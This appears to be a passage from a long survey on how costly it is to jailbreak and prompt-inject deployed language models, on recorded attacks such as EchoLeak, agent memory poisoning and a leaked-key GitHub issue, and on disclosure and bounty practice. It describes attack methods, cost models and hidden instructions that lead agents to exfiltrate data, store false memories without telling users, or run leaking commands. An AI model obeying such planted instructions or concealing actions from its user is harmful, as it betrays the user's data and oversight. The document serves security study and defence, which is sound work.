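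Anthropic added Constitutional Classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described a successor in January 2026. The successor screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reported that this system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and that 1,700 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that broke some of the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers.

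### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They record how long an expert needs to find one, and they have found one in every system the institute has tested.

The 40-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from tests for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Breaking the safeguards took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. Even so, the finished attacks worked about equally well on both.

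The comparison probably overstates the difference between the models. The tester broke the first with a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. The second required a new attack, but if someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

Jailbreaks for other harmful requests often took the testers much less time, and some requests needed no jailbreak. The difference in time is partly because some monitors detect only one kind of misuse, and partly because developers can block a topic more strictly if it has few legitimate uses.

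The testers also broke the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, much faster than those on well-defended closed models. An attacker can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which gives the cost in dollars of breaking deployed safeguards. The researchers attacked four leading models through the developers' paid interfaces, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

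The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain.

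The headline price is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find the first one:

$$\text{cost}\approx c\times(8+95s)\times\frac{1}{w}\times r$$

$c$ is the price of one query. The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests. A share $s$ of the combinations look promising, and the attacker tests each of these on another 95 requests, enough to be statistically confident that it is universal. The share of all combinations that pass both tests is $w$, so the attacker tries $1/w$ combinations on average to find one that passes. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises if many are variations on one idea. For example, if a query costs two cents, $s$ is 10%, $w$ is 5% and $r$ is 2, the estimate is 14 dollars.

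| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak (random) | Estimated cost, chemical | Estimated cost, cyber | Estimated cost, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 | $206 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
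| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The choice of method affects comparisons between domains more than comparisons between models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The careful attacker's estimate is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. The announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

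The $14,200 figure reflects a limit of the test, so it doesn't measure how strong each model is. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time. Finding none suggests that the true share is below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one. The figure is the same for both strong models and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to rank them. It also assumes that the attacker searches this collection at random, and a different method might cost much less.

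Grading errors make the biology results for the weaker models less certain. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders identified overall, and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked in biology would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten expert combinations passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Grading errors are less likely to explain the strong models' results, because human graders found no successful jailbreaks among 200 attacks on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

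Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to attack probably comes from its outer layers. When OpenAI tested the model without its production filters, the model safely refused only 5.8% of one set of high-risk biology attacks. Those attacks were unusually hard because OpenAI had built them to beat its earlier models, but the contrast with FAR.AI's results on the complete system is still large.

### What the price leaves out

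The prices cover only the query fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They don't include the work of building such software, the replacement of suspended accounts or the risk of arrest, so a real attack costs more than these prices.

An expert needs far fewer tries than a random search to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. At these rates, the expert would need one or two tries on average, while a random search would need about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, though such attacks are often the most powerful.

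The price of breaking a safeguard is a poor measure of what the attacker gets. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. An attacker may also use one jailbreak thousands of times or share it, so the cost per harmful answer can be close to zero until the developer fixes the weakness.

Attackers can also switch models when one refuses, so strong safeguards on two models do little to stop misuse that a third, equally capable model would assist. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in protecting the most capable models, because this delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

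For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will get past the safeguards. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because getting past the safeguards once is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

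OpenAI gives a partial measure of the effort spent attacking GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. One part of its automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing power needed to run the model under attack. The attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards, which outsiders can't see. The testing found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms that tested for jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

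### Computation as a common unit

The money and working hours an attack takes depend on who is attacking and what the developer charges. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion. They add up the operations for the target, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge, then plot the attack's success rate against the total.

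The tests covered three attacks on open models, with up to ten steps per request. One fits the request into ready-made templates, one has a language model rewrite the request after each failure, and one uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to it. The gradient attack uses by far the most compute because it tests 128 candidate strings at every step. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needs to succeed on half of the requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

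| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
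| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |

The rewriting attack succeeded almost equally often on the two Qwen models, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation on the larger one. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after its first round of training and became easier later, so a developer who tests only the final version could miss a safer earlier one. The computation needed also varied up to about fivefold between types of harmful request on the same model.

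Some of the extra computation reflects the larger model's size more than its resistance to attack. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the larger Qwen model, which has 14 times as many parameters, so each step took about 14 times as much computation. Attackers who target a chatbot over the internet pay whatever its developer charges instead of running the model themselves.

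The attacks also take little compute in absolute terms. A gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one chip, or about one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and none of these small models comes close to that goal. Counting operations is still a fair way to compare attacks whose steps require such different amounts of compute.

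### Developers' figures for prompt injection

Developers usually report how often a model resists prompt injection, but not what a successful attack costs. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, in which the instructions come from material the model reads. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives 99.99% and 97.13% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Cross takes the 97.13% figure second-hand from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI describes Sol's improvement over its predecessor as substantial.

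The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to the failure rates.

| Model and type of attack | Failures per attack | At least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | 2.87% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 1% |

At GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% resistance rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. As in the earlier comparison with measured rates, the real chance is probably lower because some tasks are much more vulnerable than others. An attacker who learns from failures could do better, however. If the attacker sends one email to each of 100 users' agents, the expected number of victims is about three, whether or not the attempts are independent.

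Tests with no successful attacks also need careful reading. OpenAI sent 16,600 malicious emails to "dots", its always-on agents based on GPT-6 Astra, and none succeeded. The emails went to only 100 simulated mailboxes, and emails in the same mailbox reached the same agent, so the results may not be independent. If they were, the true success rate would probably be below 0.02%, but if each mailbox is counted as one test, the result is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 3% of mailboxes.

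Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to make an email agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, which used $500 worth of tokens, or about eight cents per attempt. In a real attack, the agent's owner would pay for those tokens, so the amount of computation used is a poor measure of what prompt injection costs the attacker.

OpenAI's scores come from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may resist its attacks better than attacks from other sources. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, that would require a success rate of about 0.6% per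 attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of models. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was slightly ahead of the other two in the OpenAI figures that TechRepublic reported, but far behind in the benchmark results that Schneier on Security quoted.

| Model | Success per indirect attack, OpenAI's test | Success within 15 attempts, other benchmark |
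|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A company choosing the safest of the three for its email agent would pick Luna from OpenAI's figures and Sol from the other benchmark.

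## Recorded attacks on AI systems in use

A successful test attack doesn't show whether anyone is attempting the same attack outside the test. The evidence for that is a scattered public record that mixes demonstrations, confirmed vulnerabilities and crimes. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product under conditions they control. A confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor has acknowledged, usually by fixing it. A crime involves a real attacker and an intended victim. Headlines often treat all three alike, even though well-documented crimes are rare and demonstrations are common.

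### EchoLeak, a confirmed vulnerability

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee a single email. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began with an email containing hidden instructions. The attacker controlled only the text of the email, but Copilot could read everything that the employee who received it could. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the hidden instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically,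 which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had defences against each step. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. Another rule let the software load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The classifier's failure was a machine-learning problem, while the other two were ordinary web-security mistakes, and fixing either of those would have prevented data from being stolen without the user clicking anything.

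Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so the only known losses occurred in Aim's tests. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024 that required the user to click a link. Within a year, researchers had found a way to attack without that click.

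### Four demonstrations from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four research attacks on AI agents, none of which has a known victim.

Manifold Security studied Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can act in a user's accounts. An attacker who controls another extension that can run code on Claude's website can fake a click to start any of nine preset tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. By default the user must approve the task, but they can switch approval off. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off.

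Anthropic had already limited outside callers to the nine tasks after an earlier report, so the attacker can't write new instructions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's finding in May and closed it as part of that earlier problem. It inspected the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there, with no fix or advisory as of 14 July. The fault is in the extension's ordinary code, so the attack works whichever Claude model the user selects, and a more robust model wouldn't prevent it.

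Another team attacked the memory that personal agents keep between conversations. According to The Next Web, a single email got the agent to save the attacker's instructions in more than half of the trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack using simulated mailboxes in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They trained a small language model to write the emails by having it practise on an imitation agent. An attack counted as successful only if the victim's agent stored a false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. The table gives success rates on 56 test cases.

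| Model | Best hand-written attack, agent working alone | Trained attack, agent working alone | Trained attack, user asks about email | Trained attack, user also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases where the user asked what the agent had done. It usually revealed the attack, but the user would still have to notice and delete the memory. The tests also began with the email already in the mailbox, so they don't measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

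Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than £75. Ten bad training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole. The attacker here controls the model itself, and the victim has to download it. In experiments by Anthropic and its research partners, 250 malicious documents in the original training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

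The last of the four studies tracked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Slack and Dropbox, without attacking them. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed over about six weeks. The nine-minute figure covers all the connectors together, and works out at an average of fewer than three changes each. More worryingly, 21 connectors that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. A company may therefore have approved a connector that can now do much more than it could when it was approved.

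### Criminal tools and vendors' counts

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through planted instructions. This is evidence that criminals expect such attacks to be worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many victims there are or what they have lost.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from Check Point, a security vendor whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. Check Point's report also describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust in every session, so one successful attack keeps working.

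The 1% figure is the share of prompts that a detector flagged as attacks, not the share of agents that attackers took over. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of its detections would be mistakes. The increase may also partly reflect a better detector or customers connecting more agents to outside material. Even if every detection were a real attack, most attacks would probably fail. If they succeeded as often as they did in OpenAI's tests, then of the 10,000 attacks in a million prompts, about 21 would succeed against GPT-6 Astra and 287 against GPT-6 Sol. Criminals' attacks may be cruder than OpenAI's, which would lower those numbers.

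Other counts measure how many products are vulnerable. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick the agents in four of them into handing over personal data. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack that works on agents in five products, including Chrome and Edge. Neither count shows how often criminals attack these products.

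### What is missing from the record

Victims may never notice an attack. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the only visible trace looked like a broken image. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, was even harder to spot. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in any log on the user's computer or the employer's network.

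Companies can also leave many attacks unreported. Laws often require them to report thefts of personal data, but a company that blocks an attack or loses only its own documents can usually stay silent. Vendors that fix a flaw on their own servers may have little reason to announce it, since customers don't need to install anything.

Researchers, by contrast, have good reason to publish when an attack works. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 on flaws in products including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. His work alone would cause a jump that month in a chart of published flaws. Failed attacks are rarely reported, and the email challenge with 6,000 unsuccessful attempts is an exception. The record therefore probably understates how common crimes are and overstates how easy products are to break.

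### Whether real attackers need sophisticated methods

Researchers have most closely examined crimes involving an older kind of AI system. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, using data from a security company's deep learning detector. The criminals controlled the contents of their pages, and the detector could only classify pages as phishing or not. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so the company's experts had to check them by hand.

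Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that had been known for decades. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients, the slopes that guide most academic attacks on image classifiers. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, found no such case either.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers often study the wrong attacker. Researchers tend to attack a model on its own, but deployed models can be part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence, for example, has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attackers who send many trial messages, and attackers don't get the verdict at once, so they may not learn what gave them away.

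Academic papers also tend to measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

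The argument is convincing about cost, but the evidence about gradients is weaker. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the experts would never have seen a page designed well enough to be confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't use gradients.

More recent work supports their view of ordinary intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on computer networks can't see inside the detector and do better with simple changes that require no knowledge of it. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers who don't compute gradients could still try random changes and keep the best one, much as the gradient attack does. Another reason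 not to rely on secrecy is that an attacker can train a substitute classifier, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did.

Simple tricks and academic attacks are harder to tell apart with language models, because anyone can write a prompt injection in plain English. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the crudest injections are becoming less effective. Five standard hand-written attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, while a trained attacker usually succeeded when the agent worked alone. Training that attacker involved gradients, but a criminal who obtained a copy could use it without understanding them.

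### What changes when the system can act

After a fooled phishing detector lets through a bad page, a person still has to type in a password, but a fooled agent can do the damage itself. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports security researcher Ariel Fogel's warning that a prompt injection can now set off a chain of real actions, where it once produced only a bad answer.

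In December 2025 the firm Aikido Security disclosed that one of its researchers, Rein Daelman, had hidden instructions in an issue submitted to the public code repository of Google's Gemini CLI. An AI agent with access to the project's secrets then ran commands that leaked Google's access keys. Daelman needed only the ability to submit an issue. SmarterArticles reports that Google fixed the flaw within four days.

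Agents are also gaining more ways to change data. Between mid-May and the end of June 2026, the number of ChatGPT connector actions that can delete or overwrite data rose from 798 to 2,415, according to PromptArmor. Most of the increase came from growth in the whole catalogue, but the share of actions that can change data also rose, from 27.6% to 31.5%. On Claude, that share fell slightly. Connectors can also send data to services the user doesn't expect. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of Claude's 487 connectors appear to pass requests to a second AI service.

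Apruzzese and colleagues' own reasoning about cost suggests that attackers will respond to these changes. An attack pays when

$$N\,p\,v > C$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $p$ is the chance of success against each, $v$ is the average gain from a success and $C$ is the total cost. Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 to attack 100,000 users' systems and succeeds against 0.2% of them. If each of those 200 successes only produces a misleading answer worth $1 to the criminal, the attack loses almost all the money. If each one lets the criminal take $100 through an agent that can make payments, it brings in $20,000.

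Better tools also reduce the cost of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than finding one adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker already writes a new email for each false memory without further search, and the criminal tools that Underhill reports could spread development costs over many attackers.

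## Finding, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities in models

EchoLeak went through coordinated disclosure, the process software companies have long used for vulnerabilities. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and the public learns of the flaw afterwards. This worked fairly well for EchoLeak because much of the problem was in ordinary web software, but it works much less well for flaws in the trained model itself.

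Two invented examples show how a flaw in ordinary software differs from one in a model. In the first, an image viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a picture's title but never checks the title's length. A longer title overwrites adjacent memory, and a carefully built file can use this to make the viewer run an attacker's code. The second is a jailbreak in which a chatbot answers a forbidden request in 14 of 20 attempts when the user presents it as part of a certain kind of story.

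### From specification to root cause

No program should write outside the memory set aside for it, so nobody will dispute that the viewer is faulty. The chatbot's developer has rules too, but someone has to judge whether a particular answer breaks them. Users also expect a model to make some mistakes. As Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Specification therefore applies to models only as far as the developer has written down what the model should and shouldn't do.

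Vendors can reproduce reported vulnerabilities in models as they do in other software, but it takes more work. If a file viewer crashes whenever it opens a malicious file, the vendor can confirm the report in a minute. If a jailbreak works 70% of the time, a vendor who tries it once has a 30% chance of seeing a refusal and wrongly rejecting the report. Ten tries nearly eliminate that risk, so a good report gives the success rate and the number of attempts. It should also identify the model version, since vendors update hosted models without notice, but users often can't see which version they have.

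Root cause is the part of software vulnerability reporting that applies least well to AI models. A programmer can trace a crash to the line that copies a title without checking its length, but no line of code is at fault in a jailbreak, because the behaviour comes from the model's parameters as a whole. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) note that a model's weakness may come from poor data, reused weights or code, and that proving which one caused it may be impossible. They also argue that naming the general weakness reveals little, since nearly every model is open to the same kinds of attack. Recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit would be more useful.

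### Patching, and testing the patch

The viewer needs one extra check, which rejects every title over 64 bytes, including those nobody has tried. The chatbot's developer can train the model to refuse the story trick, but training changes parameters that also affect unrelated answers. PIPETTE compared collections of attacks and found that more examples don't guarantee a better result.

Adding a filter avoids retraining the model but may block harmless requests. Anthropic says it deliberately gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so that they miss fewer dangerous requests even though they block many harmless ones. *Securing AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises the security community to expect slow, partial fixes that are expensive or reduce performance. It recommends that disclosures focus more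 on ways to limit the damage than on patches.

After fixing a flaw in a file viewer, programmers keep the malicious file that exploited it and open that file in every new version, a practice called regression testing. A saved jailbreak prompt is a weaker test because it covers only one wording and the chatbot may refuse it by chance. If the repaired chatbot refuses the prompt 20 times out of 20, the prompt's true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 refusals in a row.

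The tests are still worth running, perhaps more so than for ordinary software, because a later version can be less robust, as Fable 5.1 was against persuasion. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors keep the samples from every accepted report and automatically recheck them periodically.

### Numbers and scores

The CVE system, managed by the non-profit MITRE, has assigned standard numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities since 1999. It defines a vulnerability as requiring harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The viewer's flaw qualifies, and so did EchoLeak. It is doubtful that the jailbreak qualifies, because the user gets forbidden text but no data leaks and nothing stops working.

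CVE numbers were already assigned inconsistently in older cases. One went to a flaw in an email filter by the security company Proofpoint, which revealed enough about the filter's scores for an attacker to train a copy. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT, a body that coordinates disclosure, published a notice, but the flaw got no CVE number. Jailbreaks are also hard to count. Bieringer and colleagues observe that there can be dozens or hundreds of ways to compute an attack on the same weakness, and giving each a separate number would overwhelm a process built for a modest flow of distinct bugs.

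Software vulnerabilities also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The US government had suspended access to Fable 5 shortly after its launch over an alleged jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate such findings.

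The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find it

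If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without being fixed, because other tools can now find the same flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means scores need to be dated and reviewed from time to time.

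### Disclosure and updates

In ordinary disclosure, the finder stays silent for an agreed period, often 90 days, while the vendor prepares a patch. This has worked for a model too. In 2023, researchers found that they could make ChatGPT repeat its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. But for many flaws in models, Bieringer and colleagues doubt that a fix will be ready when the period ends. They suggest that organizations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that vendors can use each batch in the next round of training.

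The viewer's flaw affects only one vendor's product, unless others copied its code. The story trick may work on several companies' chatbots even though they share no code, so a finder who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems for this reason.

The last step is easier for a hosted chatbot than for the viewer. The developer changes the model on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once, whereas many people will keep running the old viewer for years. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or modified.

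### Ordinary bugs around the model

All the steps carry over when the fault is in conventional code. Cattell and colleagues list CVE numbers for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, software libraries that many machine-learning systems depend on. A flaw that lets one customer read another's chats is also an ordinary bug, so programmers can find its cause and test a patch.

Participants in a CVE Program forum in July 2026 reported that AI tools were finding so many software bugs that it had become harder to check them, fix them and assign them CVE numbers.

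### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They used these lists to avoid including companies just because they advertised themselves as AI companies. They looked for disclosure policies on bounty platforms, in web searches, on the companies' own sites and in the standard file where websites list security contacts. Two researchers separately classified 100 of the 422 passages on AI and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

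They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. The table shows how often policies put some of the main types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
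| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction (copying) of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies don't discuss AI. The paper's 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on three mentions out of 11. There is still a clear pattern of vendors readily accepting flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs or threaten their own property.

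Their reasons for excluding the rest largely match the steps that fail. The most common were that a flaw had no demonstrable security impact, that it was expected behaviour and that nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense if security means only protecting customers from one another, but a jailbreaker might also use the answer to harm other people.

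Piao and colleagues studied written policies, which don't show how companies treat the reports they receive. A company may fix a reported prompt injection even if its policy never mentions AI, or ignore it despite having a detailed policy. Policies also change quickly, and the survey's record of changes ends in August 2025.

Policies matter to researchers partly because testing a chatbot for harmful answers can break its terms of use. Among companies with a policy, 67% of those that mentioned AI offered some legal protection to good-faith researchers, compared with 18% of the others. Of 33 programmes with public reward amounts, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other bugs, nine paid more and four paid less.

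### Bounties for jailbreaks

Some developers pay for jailbreaks through separate programmes. Anthropic, which handles ordinary bugs in its systems through a different channel, offers up to $35,000 in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a model for testing. Anthropic grades the answers at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

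In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a set of principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around AI safeguards. The principles build on the NCSC's existing guidance on software disclosure and the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan competition, as Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should define clearly what counts as success, find and deal with the weaknesses it can discover itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers.

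The two agencies welcomed the new bounties but warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several of the hardest questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public the programmes should be.

### Extending the old system or building a new one

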